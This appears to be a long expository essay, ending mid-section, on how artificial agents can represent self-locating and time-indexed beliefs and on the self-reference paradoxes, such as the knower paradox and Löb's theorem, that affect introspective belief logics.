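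Moore's paradox changes in the same way. Suppose the restarted robot mistakenly thinks it is unit 8 and that unit 7 is still using last week's map. It can then believe "door 4 is locked at noon, and unit 7 does not now believe that it is". The belief is false, because the robot that holds it is unit 7. But the robot can't discover this by reflecting on its own beliefs alone, because it also needs to know that it is unit 7.

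Perry did not change the account of propositions and looked instead at the state an agent is in when it believes one. In one example, David Hume, in his study, thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", and a madman called Heimson, who takes himself to be Hume, thinks the same words. On Perry's account they are in the same belief state, but Hume believes a truth about Hume and Heimson believes a falsehood about Heimson. On Lewis's account they believe the same thing, which is true at Hume's position and false at Heimson's. The choice between these accounts may not matter much for a machine, because a stored sentence containing "I" can serve as Perry's belief state, and the set of centred worlds at which it is true is Lewis's content.

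### A logic with terms for "self" and "now"

Lespérance and Levesque, in *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (1990), drew on both philosophers for a modal logic of knowledge and action. In this logic, *self* refers to the agent whose viewpoint is in use, *now* refers to the time of that viewpoint, and "here" is the position of self. Each formula is true or false at an index, which, like a centred world, consists of a world, an agent and a time.

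Knowledge works much as belief does in the usual possible-worlds reading, but one index is accessible from another instead of one world from another. An index (w′, a′, t′) is accessible from (w, a, t) if, as far as agent a knows at time t in w, the actual world may be w′, a may be a′, and the time may be t′. Know(φ) is true at an index if φ is true at every index accessible from it. Two further operators change the viewpoint:

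- By(a, φ) means that φ is true from the viewpoint of agent a.
- At(t, φ) means that φ is true from the viewpoint of time t.

Lespérance and Levesque constrain accessibility to suit knowledge, and mention that different constraints would give a logic of belief. If Bel is that logic's operator, "I will believe at noon that the door is open" becomes At(12, Bel(¬P)), and "unit 7 will believe at noon that the door is open" becomes By(unit 7, At(12, Bel(¬P))). The restarted robot believes only the formula that names unit 7.

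They developed the logic to find out what a robot has to know before it can act. Their robot, ROB, moves on a grid. It can go forward one square, turn 90 degrees, sense what is on its square, and pick up an object there. In their definition, ROB can achieve a goal by a simple action if it knows which action that is and knows that the action will achieve the goal.

Suppose ROB is on square (3, 5) and knows that its hand is empty and that there is an object on (3, 5). Lespérance and Levesque prove that this knowledge is not enough for ROB to be able to get an object by picking one up, because ROB may not know that it is on (3, 5). If ROB instead knows that there is an object *here*, it is able to, even if it doesn't know where on the grid it is. The same problem arises with names: an agent a who knows that there is an object where a is may be unable to pick it up, because he may not know that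 he is a.

Knowing an object's relative position is also enough when the object is further away. If ROB knows that its hand is empty and that an object is one square ahead, it can go forward and pick the object up. ROB needn't know which way it is facing. From square (3, 5), the square ahead is (4, 5) if ROB faces along the first axis of the grid and (3, 6) if it faces along the second, but the same plan works in both cases. An earlier theory of ability by Robert C. Moore (not the Moore of the paradox) required the agent to know *of itself*, in the de re sense, that its action would achieve the goal. Lespérance and Levesque argue that such knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for ability.

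The robot can use objective knowledge once it can connect that knowledge to its own position, as a traveller does with a map. If ROB is on (3, 5) with an empty hand, and knows that the only object of a certain shape is on (3, 5), it can sense its own square, recognise the shape, and work out that it is on (3, 5). Unit 7 could learn its identity in the same way by reading the label on its casing, as long as it knows that the casing is its own.

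To simplify reasoning about plans with several steps, Lespérance and Levesque assume in their logic that agents keep whatever they know. If the same rule applied to belief, the robot in the door example that believed at 9:00 that the door would be locked at noon would still believe it at noon, and the old map could never mislead it. A logic for foreseen mistakes therefore has to drop this assumption.

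### Storing another agent's "I"

A robot also has to store the beliefs that other agents have about themselves. If the sweeper sends the message "I am stuck", the delivery robot should record that the sweeper believes that it* is stuck. If the delivery robot copies the message word for word into its own store, it will believe that it is itself stuck.

Rapaport found that almost no existing AI systems could handle beliefs of this kind. An earlier design by Anthony Maida and Stuart Shapiro, which he was building on, shows the problem. It used a semantic network, in which nodes stand for concepts and propositions, and labelled arcs connect them. In the network for "John believes that he* is rich", one node stood for both John and "he". "John believes that John is rich" had exactly the same network, so the system went from one to the other without applying any rule of inference. But if John has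 amnesia, one can be true and the other false.

Rapaport's version represents John with two nodes. One stands for John as the system thinks of him. The other is part of the beliefs that the system attributes to John, and stands for John as he thinks of himself. An arc labelled EGO marks the second node as the one John would call "me". If the system later learns that someone John has beliefs about is John himself, it adds a proposition stating this but does not assume that John knows it.

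Nested beliefs work in the same way. For "Bill believes that Stu believes that Hector is philosophical", the system has one node for Bill as the system conceives of him, another for Stu as Bill conceives of him, and a third for Hector as Bill believes Stu conceives of him. The system can access Stu's concept of Hector only through its own representation of Bill's representation of it, and Rapaport points out that people have the same limitation.

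Rapaport also suggested using the EGO arc for beliefs the system has about itself, such as the belief that it* is a computer. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker had claimed that machines can't be agents because they lack a first-person perspective, and Rapaport thought the arc opened up exciting possibilities here. But an arc labelled EGO differs from other arcs only if something in the system treats it differently, for example by moving the system's own wheels when what the marked node represents is in danger.

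### Putting "now" outside the language

In *Now*, Ismail argues that this special treatment should come from how an agent connects reasoning with action. In his design, the formulas that express the agent's beliefs contain no indexicals.

He first reduces the indexicals that matter for action to "I" and "now". "Here", for example, is where I am now, and "you" are the one I am addressing now. He then claims that "I" is not an indexical in a language of thought. The English word "I" refers to different people because different people say it, but a language of thought is private to one agent, so its "I" is a constant that always refers to that agent. "Now" is still an indexical, because one agent thinks at many times.

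Ismail's agent has two layers that matter here. The upper layer contains beliefs in an ordinary logical language, in which each fact that can change comes with a term for the time at which it holds. The lower layer handles perception and movement, and contains a variable NOW whose value is the term for the current time. Rules of the form "whenever S, do A" connect the layers. The agent does A when it believes that S holds at the time given by NOW's current value.

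He runs Perry's supermarket through this design. The agent has the rule "whenever I am messy, fix it".

1. At 12:00 the value of NOW is t1. The agent has no belief that it is messy at t1, and the rule does nothing.
2. At 12:01 the value is t2. The agent now believes that the author of "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" is messy at t2. The rule still does nothing.
3. At 12:02 the value is t3. The agent learns that it is that author, infers that it is messy at t3, and fixes the sack.

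The agent also knows the clock time at each step, but that knowledge plays no part in what it does.

Ismail reports that Lespérance and Levesque suggested another way to keep track of time. The agent would replace every "now" in its store with a constant, add one sentence stating that this constant equals "now", and update only that sentence as time passes. Ismail objects that the agent would then erase one of its beliefs at every clock tick and have no memory of having held it. In his own design, the agent doesn't need to erase anything. When NOW moves from t1 to t2, the belief that the alarm sounded at t1 stays in the store and is now about a past event.

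A weakness of the design, at least in the simple form Ismail presents, is that the agent can add beliefs but can't give them up. It would still believe that door 4 is locked, whatever map it loaded. Ismail also doesn't make "I" an ordinary name. He says that it is psychologically marked for action, and "fix it" moves the agent's own hands. So the first person still has a special role in his design, but now in the rules instead of the formulas.

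### When "now" moves on

Suppose the robot is certain at 9:00 that it is 9:00 and that the staff meeting is starting now. At 10:00 it should be certain that the meeting started at 9:00, and it should no longer believe that the meeting is starting now. Nothing has made it doubt its earlier beliefs, and the meeting's starting time has not changed.

The standard Bayesian rule, conditionalization, can't produce this change. An agent that learns something sets its credence in every incompatible possibility to 0 and scales up the rest in proportion until they add up to 1. A possibility that starts at 0 therefore stays there. At 9:00 the robot gives credence 0 to every centred world whose marked time is 10:00, so it can't come to believe that it is 10:00 by conditionalizing on a later clock reading. Lewis remarked that decision theory would need to change very little to accommodate de se attitudes.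 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this problem as the place where more change is needed, and describes a general consensus that the Bayesian rules have to be amended or supplemented in some way.

One repair is to move the marked times forward before conditionalizing. In the post *Belief update*, the agent first works out how much time may have passed, then shifts its earlier credences by that amount, and finally conditionalizes on its new evidence. Suppose the robot has been charging since 9:00 and has credence 0.8 that this took one hour and 0.2 that it took two. After the shift, it has credence 0.8 that it is 10:00 and 0.2 that it is 11:00. It then sees that the canteen is open, which is certain at 11:00 and has a probability of 0.25 at 10:00. Since 0.8 × 0.25 and 0.2 × 1 are both 0.2, the two times become equally likely. Throughout, the robot stays certain that the meeting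 started at 9:00.

Sarah Moss, in *Updating as Communication* (2012), compares updating one's beliefs over time to a conversation. If Andy tells Mike "my trousers are on fire", Mike has to translate this into the belief that Andy's trousers are on fire, not his own. Moss thinks that a later self is in roughly Mike's position when it draws on the beliefs of its earlier self. It first uses what it recalls from the earlier self to form a hypothetical set of credences, and then adjusts these for what it has really learned since.

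On her account, the belief that one self passes to the other contains neither "I" nor "now". At 9:00 the robot is certain that it is 9:00, so "the meeting is starting now" and "the meeting starts at 9:00" are then equivalent for it, and it passes on the second. At 10:00 the robot is certain that it is 10:00, and combines this with the belief it was passed to get "the meeting started an hour ago".

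Namjoong Kim (2009) proposed a more direct route, in which the agent carries over the credence it had in "it rains today" on Wednesday to "it rained yesterday" on Thursday.

Moss's account requires every de se belief to have such a substitute, and some philosophers doubt that every one does. For example, a robot whose clock has stopped may believe that the lights are flickering now but be unable to tell the time. Moss and Robert Stalnaker allow the substitute to be about a particular time picked out directly, as in "the lights flickered at that moment", which helps if the later self can remember the moment. The comparison with conversation is also imperfect because a speaker passes on one thing at a time, while a later self inherits a whole set of beliefs at once.

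But the comparison does fit the case of the old map. Just as people don't have to believe everything they hear, a robot that learns somebody has tampered with its memory can treat its earlier self as an unreliable witness. The post *person moments make sense of anthropics* describes the relation to a past self similarly. If you know that you exist one second later than someone who knew it was 12:00, you can rule out every time but one second past 12:00. You learn this from your relation to that person, not by assuming that whatever was true of them is true of you.

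An agent can also lose evidence about its position. The robot may read a clock at 9:00 and then spend the morning in a storeroom without one. Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that such an agent should keep the beliefs that its earlier evidence supported, even if its present evidence no longer does. One reason is that dropping them would foreseeably make the agent's beliefs less accurate. Another is that it would expose the agent to sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. By this standard, a robot that once read "unit 7" on its casing should keep believing that it is unit 7 after the label has fallen off.

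### Copies and replaced code

The definition of "My later self will believe P" assumes that an individual has exactly one agent-moment at noon, but software can break this assumption. Suppose an engineer copies all of unit 7's memory into unit 8 at 10:00, and only unit 7 loads the old map at noon. The 9:00 robot then has two continuations. At noon, one believes that door 4 is open and the other believes that it is locked. "My later self will believe that the door is open" therefore has no clear truth value at 9:00. The robot has to specify whether it means that some continuation will believe this, which is true, or that every continuation will, which is false.

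Copying can also give a robot a false belief about which unit it is. If the 9:00 robot had stored "I am unit 7" before it was copied, both machines now have that entry, and it is false in unit 8, which puts unit 8 in Heimson's position. Ismail could treat "I" as a constant because only one thinker uses each language of thought, but here two thinkers have the same sentences. Copying doesn't affect whether an entry like "door 4 is locked at noon" is true, but every entry that contains "I" or "here" needs checking.

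*person moments make sense of anthropics* mentions a similar case in which someone is replicated and two later people both remember being that person. Even if the earlier person was certain of her location, the later two can't simply take over this certainty, because a person with those memories could be in either place. How an agent should divide its credence among positions it can't tell apart is a disputed question, best known from the Sleeping Beauty problem.

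Replacing an agent's code makes it unclear whether the agent has a later self at all. Engineers might install a new program in unit 7 overnight while keeping its body and memories, or they might move the program and memories to a new body and scrap the old one. There may be no discoverable answer to which of these machines is the old robot. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) points out that research in AI and economics usually assumes that each agent has a well-defined identity, whereas designers of AI systems have to specify where one agent ends and another begins. They could treat a fleet of twelve robots as one agent with twelve bodies. "What I will believe at noon" would then depend on the memories of all twelve.

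The designers' choice determines what "my later self" refers to, but it gives the 9:00 robot no new reason to trust what that self believes. The old map is equally out of date whether the robot regards the machine that loads the map as itself, a successor or a stranger. The boundary does matter in planning, because it determines whose future actions the robot counts as its own.

### Is de se belief really special?

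Some philosophers think the importance of "I" is an illusion. Ruth Millikan, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), imagined creatures that each have a private name they use only in thoughts about themselves. John might call himself "JP". These creatures wouldn't need a word whose reference changes from speaker to speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this shows only that de se beliefs don't need indexicals, since John's thoughts about "JP" are still de se. Ismail agrees with Millikan in part, and his constant "I" is very close to one of her private names.

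Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), and Ofra Magidor, in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), object that Perry's case is just another example of Gottlob Frege's much older puzzle about how someone can believe something about an object under one name and not under another. Cappelen and Dever retell the supermarket story with a shopper who wants to tell Clark Kent that Kent is making a mess. The shopper keeps passing Superman until he realises that Superman is Clark Kent. His beliefs and behaviour then change just as Perry's did, although he has learned nothing about himself. So whatever solves Frege's puzzle should also solve Perry's.

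This may be a good objection to Lewis, who changed his whole theory of what people believe to deal with such cases. But it doesn't show that de se beliefs are like all others. Even if the solution to Frege's puzzle is that people believe things under guises, or ways of thinking of an object, beliefs under the guise that each of us uses only for ourselves are still a distinctive group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Perry already believed of the messy shopper, under various descriptions, that the shopper was making a mess. He lacked the belief that he was making a mess under the guise he used only for himself.

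Cappelen and Dever also deny that de se beliefs are needed to explain action, an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with suggestions of Magidor's. They imagine a god who can close a door just by thinking "the door is closed", and who acts without any beliefs about itself. They explain human action by differences in ability. Mike and his friend Andy may both believe that Mike's trousers are on fire and want Mike to drop to the ground and roll. Mike does so because he can move Mike's body, whereas Andy can only shout. Stephan Torre and Dilip Ninan have both questioned whether this kind of explanation can cover every action from start to finish. Even if some possible agents can act without de se beliefs, humans may need them.

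A central dispatcher that controls twelve robots by sending commands to their addresses is rather like Cappelen and Dever's god. It can believe that unit 7's battery is low and send unit 7 to the charger without any belief about which unit it is itself. A robot with its own controller could do something similar if an engineer wired it so that the belief "unit 7's battery is low" drove its wheels to the charger.

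If somebody moves this controller into unit 8, it will drive unit 8 to the charger whenever unit 7's battery is low. To correct this fault, the controller has to learn a fact that isn't about anyone's battery, which it would express as "I am now in unit 8". The sceptics could reply that it only has to learn that controller C is in unit 8, and that its wiring can connect this belief to its wheels. They seem right that the wiring has to make some such connection, since a belief can't move wheels by itself. But the wiring can't specify in advance which unit the controller is in, because that changes whenever someone moves it. The controller has to store that fact and update it, whether or not philosophers count it as a special kind of belief.

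## When do beliefs about beliefs lead to contradiction?

So far, each entry in the robot's store about a belief has specified what is believed, as in "my later self will believe at noon that door 4 is open". A robot that knows about the old map could also use a more general entry, such as "everything my later self believes about doors at noon will come from the old map". The belief operator can't express this. A notation that can express it also allows sentences that refer to themselves, and some of these make it impossible to describe an ideal believer without contradiction.

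### Operators and predicates

An operator attaches to a sentence, as "not" does. B(d,12) ¬P is a formula because ¬P is a sentence. If x is a variable that ranges over things, B(d,12) x is not a formula, just as "it is not the case that Tuesday" is not English. So an operator language cannot use such variables to generalize about everything an agent believes. A belief predicate applies to the name of a sentence, as "has four words" does in "'Door 4 is open' has four words". A variable can replace a name, so with a predicate the robot can store "for every sentence x about doors, if my later self believes x at noon, then x comes from the old map".

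This is the main reason Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, prefers the predicate. In one of his examples, two software agents, Bill and Sue, search the internet for information about cool jazz, and a third, Ole, collects the results. Ole learns that Bill has visited every site that Sue has, and concludes that Bill knows everything about cool jazz that Sue knows. Ole can therefore question Bill alone and give Sue another task. An operator language could add a symbol for "knows at least as much as", but it would need another for each further notion of this kind.

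Rule three of the proposal for artificial agents allows general premises, such as "the sweeper's beliefs about doors come from its camera and are usually right", which also quantify over beliefs. If the robot could express belief only with an operator, it would have to store a separate instance of such a premise for every sentence about doors.

### The diagonal sentence

To give every sentence a name, logicians number them. Each formula gets a code number, and a language with a little arithmetic can then describe its own formulas by describing numbers. This is enough to construct a sentence about itself, without using the word "this":

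1. Take any formula with a blank in it, marked x. To diagonalise the formula is to put its own code number in the blank.
2. Consider the formula "the agent does not believe the result of diagonalising formula x". Suppose that its code number is 712.
3. Diagonalise it. The result is "the agent does not believe the result of diagonalising formula 712". Call this sentence D.
4. The result of diagonalising formula 712 is D itself. So D is true exactly when the agent does not believe D.

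The equivalence D ↔ ¬BD is a theorem of a weak theory of arithmetic, so an agent that believes the theorems of arithmetic believes this one. The same construction works for any property the language can express, a fact known as the diagonalisation lemma.

Such a sentence can arise by accident, as in an example from Bolander. A robot knows the positions of three blocks, and a user asks it to move a fourth, striped block. The robot should recognise that it knows nothing about the striped block, so that it can ask where the block is. Suppose that a sentence is about a block if it contains the block's name. Then "I know nothing about the striped block" is itself about the striped block. If the robot knows this sentence, it knows something about the striped block, so the sentence is false. But anything the robot knows must be true, so its store of knowledge becomes inconsistent.

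### Line by line

An ideal believer can never believe Moore's sentence, "P, and I do not believe P", but no contradiction follows from not believing it. D is harder to avoid believing, because an agent that doesn't believe D makes D true, and a fully introspective agent will notice this.

Suppose an agent has closure, consistency, and positive and negative introspection, and believes the theorems of arithmetic. As before, B stands for its beliefs at one time.

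1. B(D → ¬BD). This is half of the equivalence, which the agent believes because it is a theorem.
2. BD → B¬BD, by closure from line 1.
3. BD → BBD, by positive introspection.
4. ¬BD. If the agent believed D, then by lines 2 and 3 it would believe both that it believes D and that it does not. Consistency rules this out.
5. B¬BD, by negative introspection from line 4.
6. B(¬BD → D). This is the other half of the equivalence.
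7. BD, by closure from lines 5 and 6.

Line 7 contradicts line 4. The contradiction is in the description of the agent, not in the agent's beliefs, so no agent can fit the description. Bolander, who proved this result, concludes that an agent that uses the belief predicate apparently cannot have perfect introspection.

The two-world model of the locked door satisfied the same axioms without contradiction, but its language had no sentence like D. If it had one, the 9:00 robot, which considers only world u possible, would believe D exactly if D were true in u. But D would be true in u exactly if the robot did not believe D.

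Giving up negative introspection isn't always enough to avoid the contradiction. Line 4 follows from the equivalence and the axioms of belief, so it is a theorem about the agent. If the agent believes the theorems about its own beliefs as well as those of arithmetic, it therefore believes line 4, and lines 5 to 7 follow as before.

### Kaplan, Montague and Thomason

The oldest of these results, the knower paradox, concerns knowledge. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published it in 1960. In Bolander's version, S is the sentence "Mr X does not know S". Suppose that Mr X knows S. Then S is true, because nobody can know a falsehood, so he does not know S. This is a contradiction, so Mr X does not know S. That conclusion is S itself, so we have proved S. If Mr X can follow the proof, he knows S after all. Mr Y can know S without contradiction, since S is only about Mr X.

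In 1963 Montague turned this into a theorem about formal theories, and in 1980 Richmond Thomason extended it to belief. Each column of the table lists a set of assumptions that is inconsistent in a language with the belief predicate. The assumptions are given as Bolander formulates them, with the result about D for comparison. For Montague's theorem, B means "knows".

| Assumption | Montague | Thomason | Sentence D |
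|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: BP → P | Yes | No | No |
| Self-trust: B(BP → P) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent believes the theorems of arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closure: B(P → Q) → (BP → BQ) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency: ¬(BP ∧ B¬P) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Positive introspection: BP → BBP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Negative introspection: ¬BP → B¬BP | No | No | Yes |

The self-trust row is the assumption that the agent believes its own beliefs are true. Thomason doesn't assume, or need to assume, that they *are* true, which would be an unreasonable assumption about belief.

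His argument starts from two conditionals that the agent believes. By self-trust, it believes that if it believes D, then D is true. By the equivalence, it believes that if D is true, then it does not believe D. It therefore believes that if it believes D, then it does not believe D, and so it believes that it does not believe D. That is equivalent to D, so it also believes D. By positive introspection, it then believes that it believes D, which contradicts its belief that it does not. If the agent is not assumed to be consistent, it follows that the agent believes everything.

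The last column of the table doesn't list self-trust, but the agent has it anyway, because full introspection implies it. So the result about D is a special case of Thomason's. Self-trust seemed harmless in the operator language, but in a language with D it is enough to lead an otherwise reasonable believer into contradiction.

Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, gives a version of Montague's result with only two assumptions: whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows whatever the theory can prove. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know G". If the agent knew G, then G would be true and the agent would not know it. So the theory proves that the agent does not know G. It therefore proves G, so the agent knows G, which is a contradiction. The argument uses neither closure nor introspection, so giving those up doesn't remove the contradiction from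 a logic of knowledge that keeps both assumptions.

All these results depend on principles that cover every sentence in the language. A robot that trusts its beliefs about doors, but has no view on whether its beliefs in general are true, avoids these contradictions because D is not about doors. The contradictions arise for an agent that is supposed to endorse all its beliefs at once.

### Does it help to index beliefs by time?

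Let E be the sentence "my later self will not believe this sentence at noon", so that E is equivalent to ¬B(d,12) E. The 9:00 robot can believe E. For example, it might know that the noon update removes the part of its program that handles sentences about belief. By positive introspection, the robot concludes only that it believes E at 9:00, which doesn't conflict with its not believing E at noon.

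This works as long as the 9:00 robot doesn't believe that its later self will be an ideal, fully introspective believer. At noon, E amounts to "I do not now believe this sentence", so E is the noon robot's version of D. If the noon robot satisfied all the assumptions in the last column of the table, the seven-line derivation would apply to it. So a 9:00 robot that believes its noon self will satisfy them already has contradictory beliefs, whatever its own attitude to E.

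Trouble also returns if the 9:00 robot believes that it will keep its present beliefs until noon:

1. Suppose that the robot believes E at 9:00. Then it believes that it will not believe E at noon.
2. By positive introspection, it believes that it believes E now.
3. Since it expects to keep its beliefs, it believes that it will believe E at noon, which contradicts line 1.

The robot therefore can't believe E. So far this is only as bad as Moore's sentence, because the robot can go without believing E. But suppose it also believes that it will gain no new beliefs before noon. By negative introspection, it believes that it does not believe E now, so it believes that it will not believe E at noon. This is equivalent to E, so the robot believes E after all, which is a contradiction. It arises because fixing the robot's beliefs from 9:00 to noon makes the two agent-moments equivalent to one. Part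 of this follows from the rule that agents keep whatever they know, which Lespérance and Levesque adopted to simplify their logic and which ensures that the robot loses no beliefs before noon.

Perlis thinks timeless theories of belief are part of the problem. In his example, an agent has exactly two beliefs, notices this, and comes to believe "I have exactly two beliefs". This is a third belief, so it is false. The belief "I have at least two beliefs" would have remained true. He suggests that introspection happens in layers, in which an agent can at best look back on everything it believed earlier, and that the usual theories combine these layers into one.

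Delayed introspection removes the contradiction about D. Let D be about the robot's beliefs at 9:00, and let the robot inspect its 9:00 store only at 9:01. If it finds that D was not there, it concludes that D is true and believes it at 9:01. This is consistent, since D is only about 9:00. However, the robot never has a complete picture of its current beliefs, though few real systems do. Perlis mentions a hierarchy of theories in which each describes the one before, but he doesn't develop it.

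### Ann, Bob and the strongest thing Bob believes

Other agents are often easier to reason about than oneself. The delivery robot can believe "the sweeper does not believe this sentence", just as Mr Y can know S. But two agents who think about each other can also think about themselves indirectly. This matters in game theory, where each player's choice depends on what the others believe. In 2006, Adam Brandenburger and Jerome Keisler found a configuration of beliefs that two ideal players can't have:

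> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is false.

Bob's assumption is the strongest proposition he believes, meaning the one that entails everything else he believes. Let C be the claim "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is false". Bob can assume C without contradiction. Holliday and Pacuit (2016), in *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions*, imagine that Ann is a contrarian who rejects everything Bob believes except tautologies, and that Bob believes this about her.

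The problem comes when Ann believes that Bob's assumption is C. Suppose that her beliefs are consistent and closed under deduction, that she is right about what she believes, and that she is fully introspective. Then neither answer to the question "is C true?" is stable:

- If C is true, Ann believes that Bob's assumption is false. She thinks that his assumption is C, so she believes that C is false. In other words, she believes that she does not believe his assumption to be false. Since she is right about her own beliefs, she does not believe it, and C is false.
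- If C is false, Ann does not believe that Bob's assumption is false. By negative introspection she believes that she does not, so she believes that C is false. She thinks that C is Bob's assumption, so she believes that his assumption is false, and C is true.

Brandenburger and Keisler used this to prove a theorem about belief models, which game theorists use to represent what players may believe about each other. A model is complete if, for everything a player could assume about the other in a given language, the model contains a state in which the player assumes it. If the language can describe the model itself in first-order logic, no model is complete, so the players can always express something that one of them cannot assume. Holliday and Pacuit note that this affects attempts to justify some solution concepts in game theory by the players' beliefs.

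### Beliefs picked out by description

Holliday and Pacuit think that the description "Bob's assumption" is the important feature of the Ann and Bob case, and that the second player matters much less. The same argument still works when they replace "the strongest proposition that Bob believes" with "the strangest proposition that Bob believes", so denying that Bob has a strongest belief does not block the argument.

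They study such cases by adding descriptions of propositions to an operator language, and distinguish two ways of believing that a described proposition is false. Suppose that Bob's strangest belief is that the universe has 63 spatial dimensions. Ann may believe that it does not have 63 dimensions without knowing that Bob believes it does. She then believes *of* his strangest belief that it is false, which is the de re reading. Or a trusted source may tell her that Bob's strangest belief is false, and she accepts this without knowing what the belief is. This is the de dicto reading, and it allows that Ann herself believes the universe has 63 dimensions. A robot can be in the same position if it accepts that "whatever the noon update writes to my store will be false" while already believing something the update will write.

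Two kinds of contradiction can be proved in their logic. One arises if the described proposition is in fact that Ann believes it to be false. The other arises if Ann only believes that this is the described proposition, on either the de re or the de dicto reading. The Ann and Bob case is of the second kind, so Ann cannot consistently hold this belief about Bob whatever he actually believes, even if he has no opinion about her. The analysis also applies if the description picks out one of Ann's own beliefs.

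This suggests that such contradictions will be rare in practice. The entry "The strangest thing the sweeper believes is false" is harmless if the robot thinks the sweeper's strangest belief is about a door. It leads to contradiction only if the robot thinks the sweeper's strangest belief is that very proposition. But a designer can't rule this out by inspecting the entry alone, because it depends on what else the robot believes.

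### Remedies and their costs

One option is to use a language with only belief operators. Such a language has no sentence D, and the axioms of ideal belief are consistent in it. It can still express the three entries about door 4, but it can't express general claims about what an agent believes.

Perlis objects that operators are safe only because operator languages usually lack a device for self-reference. He argues that operators are no safer than predicates if the language can describe the result of replacing one expression by another in a sentence, and can assert that result. He also thinks that any reasoner with common sense needs such a device to understand remarks like "if you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr Smith', I would have known who you meant". Holliday and Pacuit's logic seems to support him, since it has operators and no arithmetic, yet contradictions appear once it contains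 descriptions of propositions. Still, using operators is probably the easiest remedy for a robot that only guides deliveries, since it doesn't need to understand remarks about wording.

One way to avoid contradiction is to keep the predicate but apply principles such as self-trust and closure only to safe sentences. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that both Montague's and Thomason's assumptions become consistent if they cover only sentences in which the predicate never applies to a variable. Bolander points out that this restriction gives up the advantage of the predicate, because an operator language can already express those sentences.

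He looks for a larger safe class with the help of a graph. Each sentence is a point, and arrows run from a sentence to the sentences it refers to:

- from "the agent believes P" to P;
- from a compound sentence to its parts;
- from a sentence about all x to each of its instances.

A sentence is self-referential if the arrows lead from it back to itself. D is self-referential, but "the agent believes that door 4 is locked" is not. The graph can show which sentences to exclude, or where to weaken the logic so that self-referential sentences do not lead to contradiction. Bolander uses such graphs to construct consistent theories that allow strong introspection.

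Excluding every sentence on a loop would be too strict. One instance of "Bill knows everything that Sue knows" is "if Sue knows that very sentence, then Bill knows it". The arrows run from the general sentence to this instance, then to "Sue knows that very sentence", and then back to the general sentence. The general sentence therefore lies on a loop, although Ole can use it safely. The general entry about the noon robot's beliefs about doors lies on a loop for the same reason, but its truth doesn't depend on itself, because it is about beliefs, not doors. A useful condition has to distinguish these cases from D, and the accident with the striped block shows that the distinction can depend on the exact definition of "about".

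One way to avoid the contradiction is to give up classical logic. The derivation for D shows that the agent can neither believe D nor fail to believe it. *Paradox and Belief* (Caie 2011) considers logics in which claims about an agent's beliefs may break classical laws, such as the law that the agent either believes D or does not. We can then keep all the principles of rational belief. Caie argues only that those who give up classical logic because of the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") should treat claims about belief the same way.

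The plausibility of this remedy depends on what a belief is. If a belief state is a division of possible worlds into those the agent leaves open and those it rules out, Caie thinks that unclassical beliefs are natural. If each belief is a separate item in the mind, they may be impossible. The delivery robot's beliefs are separate items, since they are entries in a store, and a program that searches the store for D either finds it or doesn't. So the remedy looks more promising for people than for such a robot. Holliday and Pacuit leave open whether it would deal with their version of the Ann and Bob case.

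One way to avoid contradiction is to give up some introspection. Raymond Smullyan compared logicians who believe propositions with mathematical systems that prove them, and studied reasoners who can form beliefs about self-referential sentences. He called some of these reasoners modest because they are confident in particular beliefs they have good reasons for, but not in their beliefs in general. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief fail for Smullyan's reasoners. These logics combine positive introspection with consistency or truth, and Löb's theorem then makes them inconsistent.

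Ahrenbach proposes two logics with separate operators for knowledge and belief, neither of which has positive introspection. In the stronger logic, an agent believes P only if it does not believe that it fails to know P. The weaker logic requires only that the agent not *know* that it fails to know P. He rejects the even stronger requirement that an agent who believes P should believe that it knows P, because this would bring back positive introspection.

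Ahrenbach's two logics avoid Löb's theorem but not Perlis's version of Montague's argument. Both keep the principle that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. These two assumptions lead to a contradiction if the language contains a sentence G that means "the agent does not know G". The logics are therefore consistent only in a language without such sentences, and Ahrenbach criticises defenders of the standard logics for relying on that same restriction.

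The belief half of his proposal works better on its own. Suppose there are two worlds, D is true in world 1 and false in world 2, and the agent in each world considers only the other world possible.

| World | World the agent considers possible | Does the agent believe D? | Is D true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No, because D is false in world 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | Yes, because D is true in world 1 | No |

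In both worlds D is true exactly when the agent does not believe it, as its definition requires. The agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under deduction, and it believes every theorem. But in world 1 it believes that it believes D when it does not, and in world 2 it believes that it does not believe D when it does. So an agent can be consistent about D if it is allowed to be wrong about what it believes. Replacing yes-or-no belief with probabilities makes this error very small.

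## May an agent accept a statement because its successor has proved it?

The delivery robot may adopt another agent's belief if it has a good premise about how that agent came by it. Suppose the robot builds a successor, and the successor proves P from axioms that the robot accepts. If both reason within the same formal theory, the robot usually cannot conclude P without seeing the proof, even though a valid proof seems like the best origin a belief could have. This limit follows from a theorem of mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Researchers on self-modifying AI have been working on the theorem's consequences since about 2012.

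### Proof and provability

A formal theory consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference. A proof in the theory is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A simple program can check whether a list is a proof. The usual example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe how to count, add and multiply, and allow proof by mathematical induction.

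Proofs can have code numbers just as sentences do, so PA can express "p is the code number of a proof of the sentence with code number f". It can also express "there is a proof of P in PA", which logicians write as □P. Löb's theorem needs three facts about this provability symbol:

- **Checking:** if PA proves P, then PA also proves □P, because PA can verify the steps of any given proof.
- **Closure:** PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), because a proof of P → Q and a proof of P together make a proof of Q.
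- **Introspection:** PA proves □P → □□P, which is the checking fact stated inside PA.

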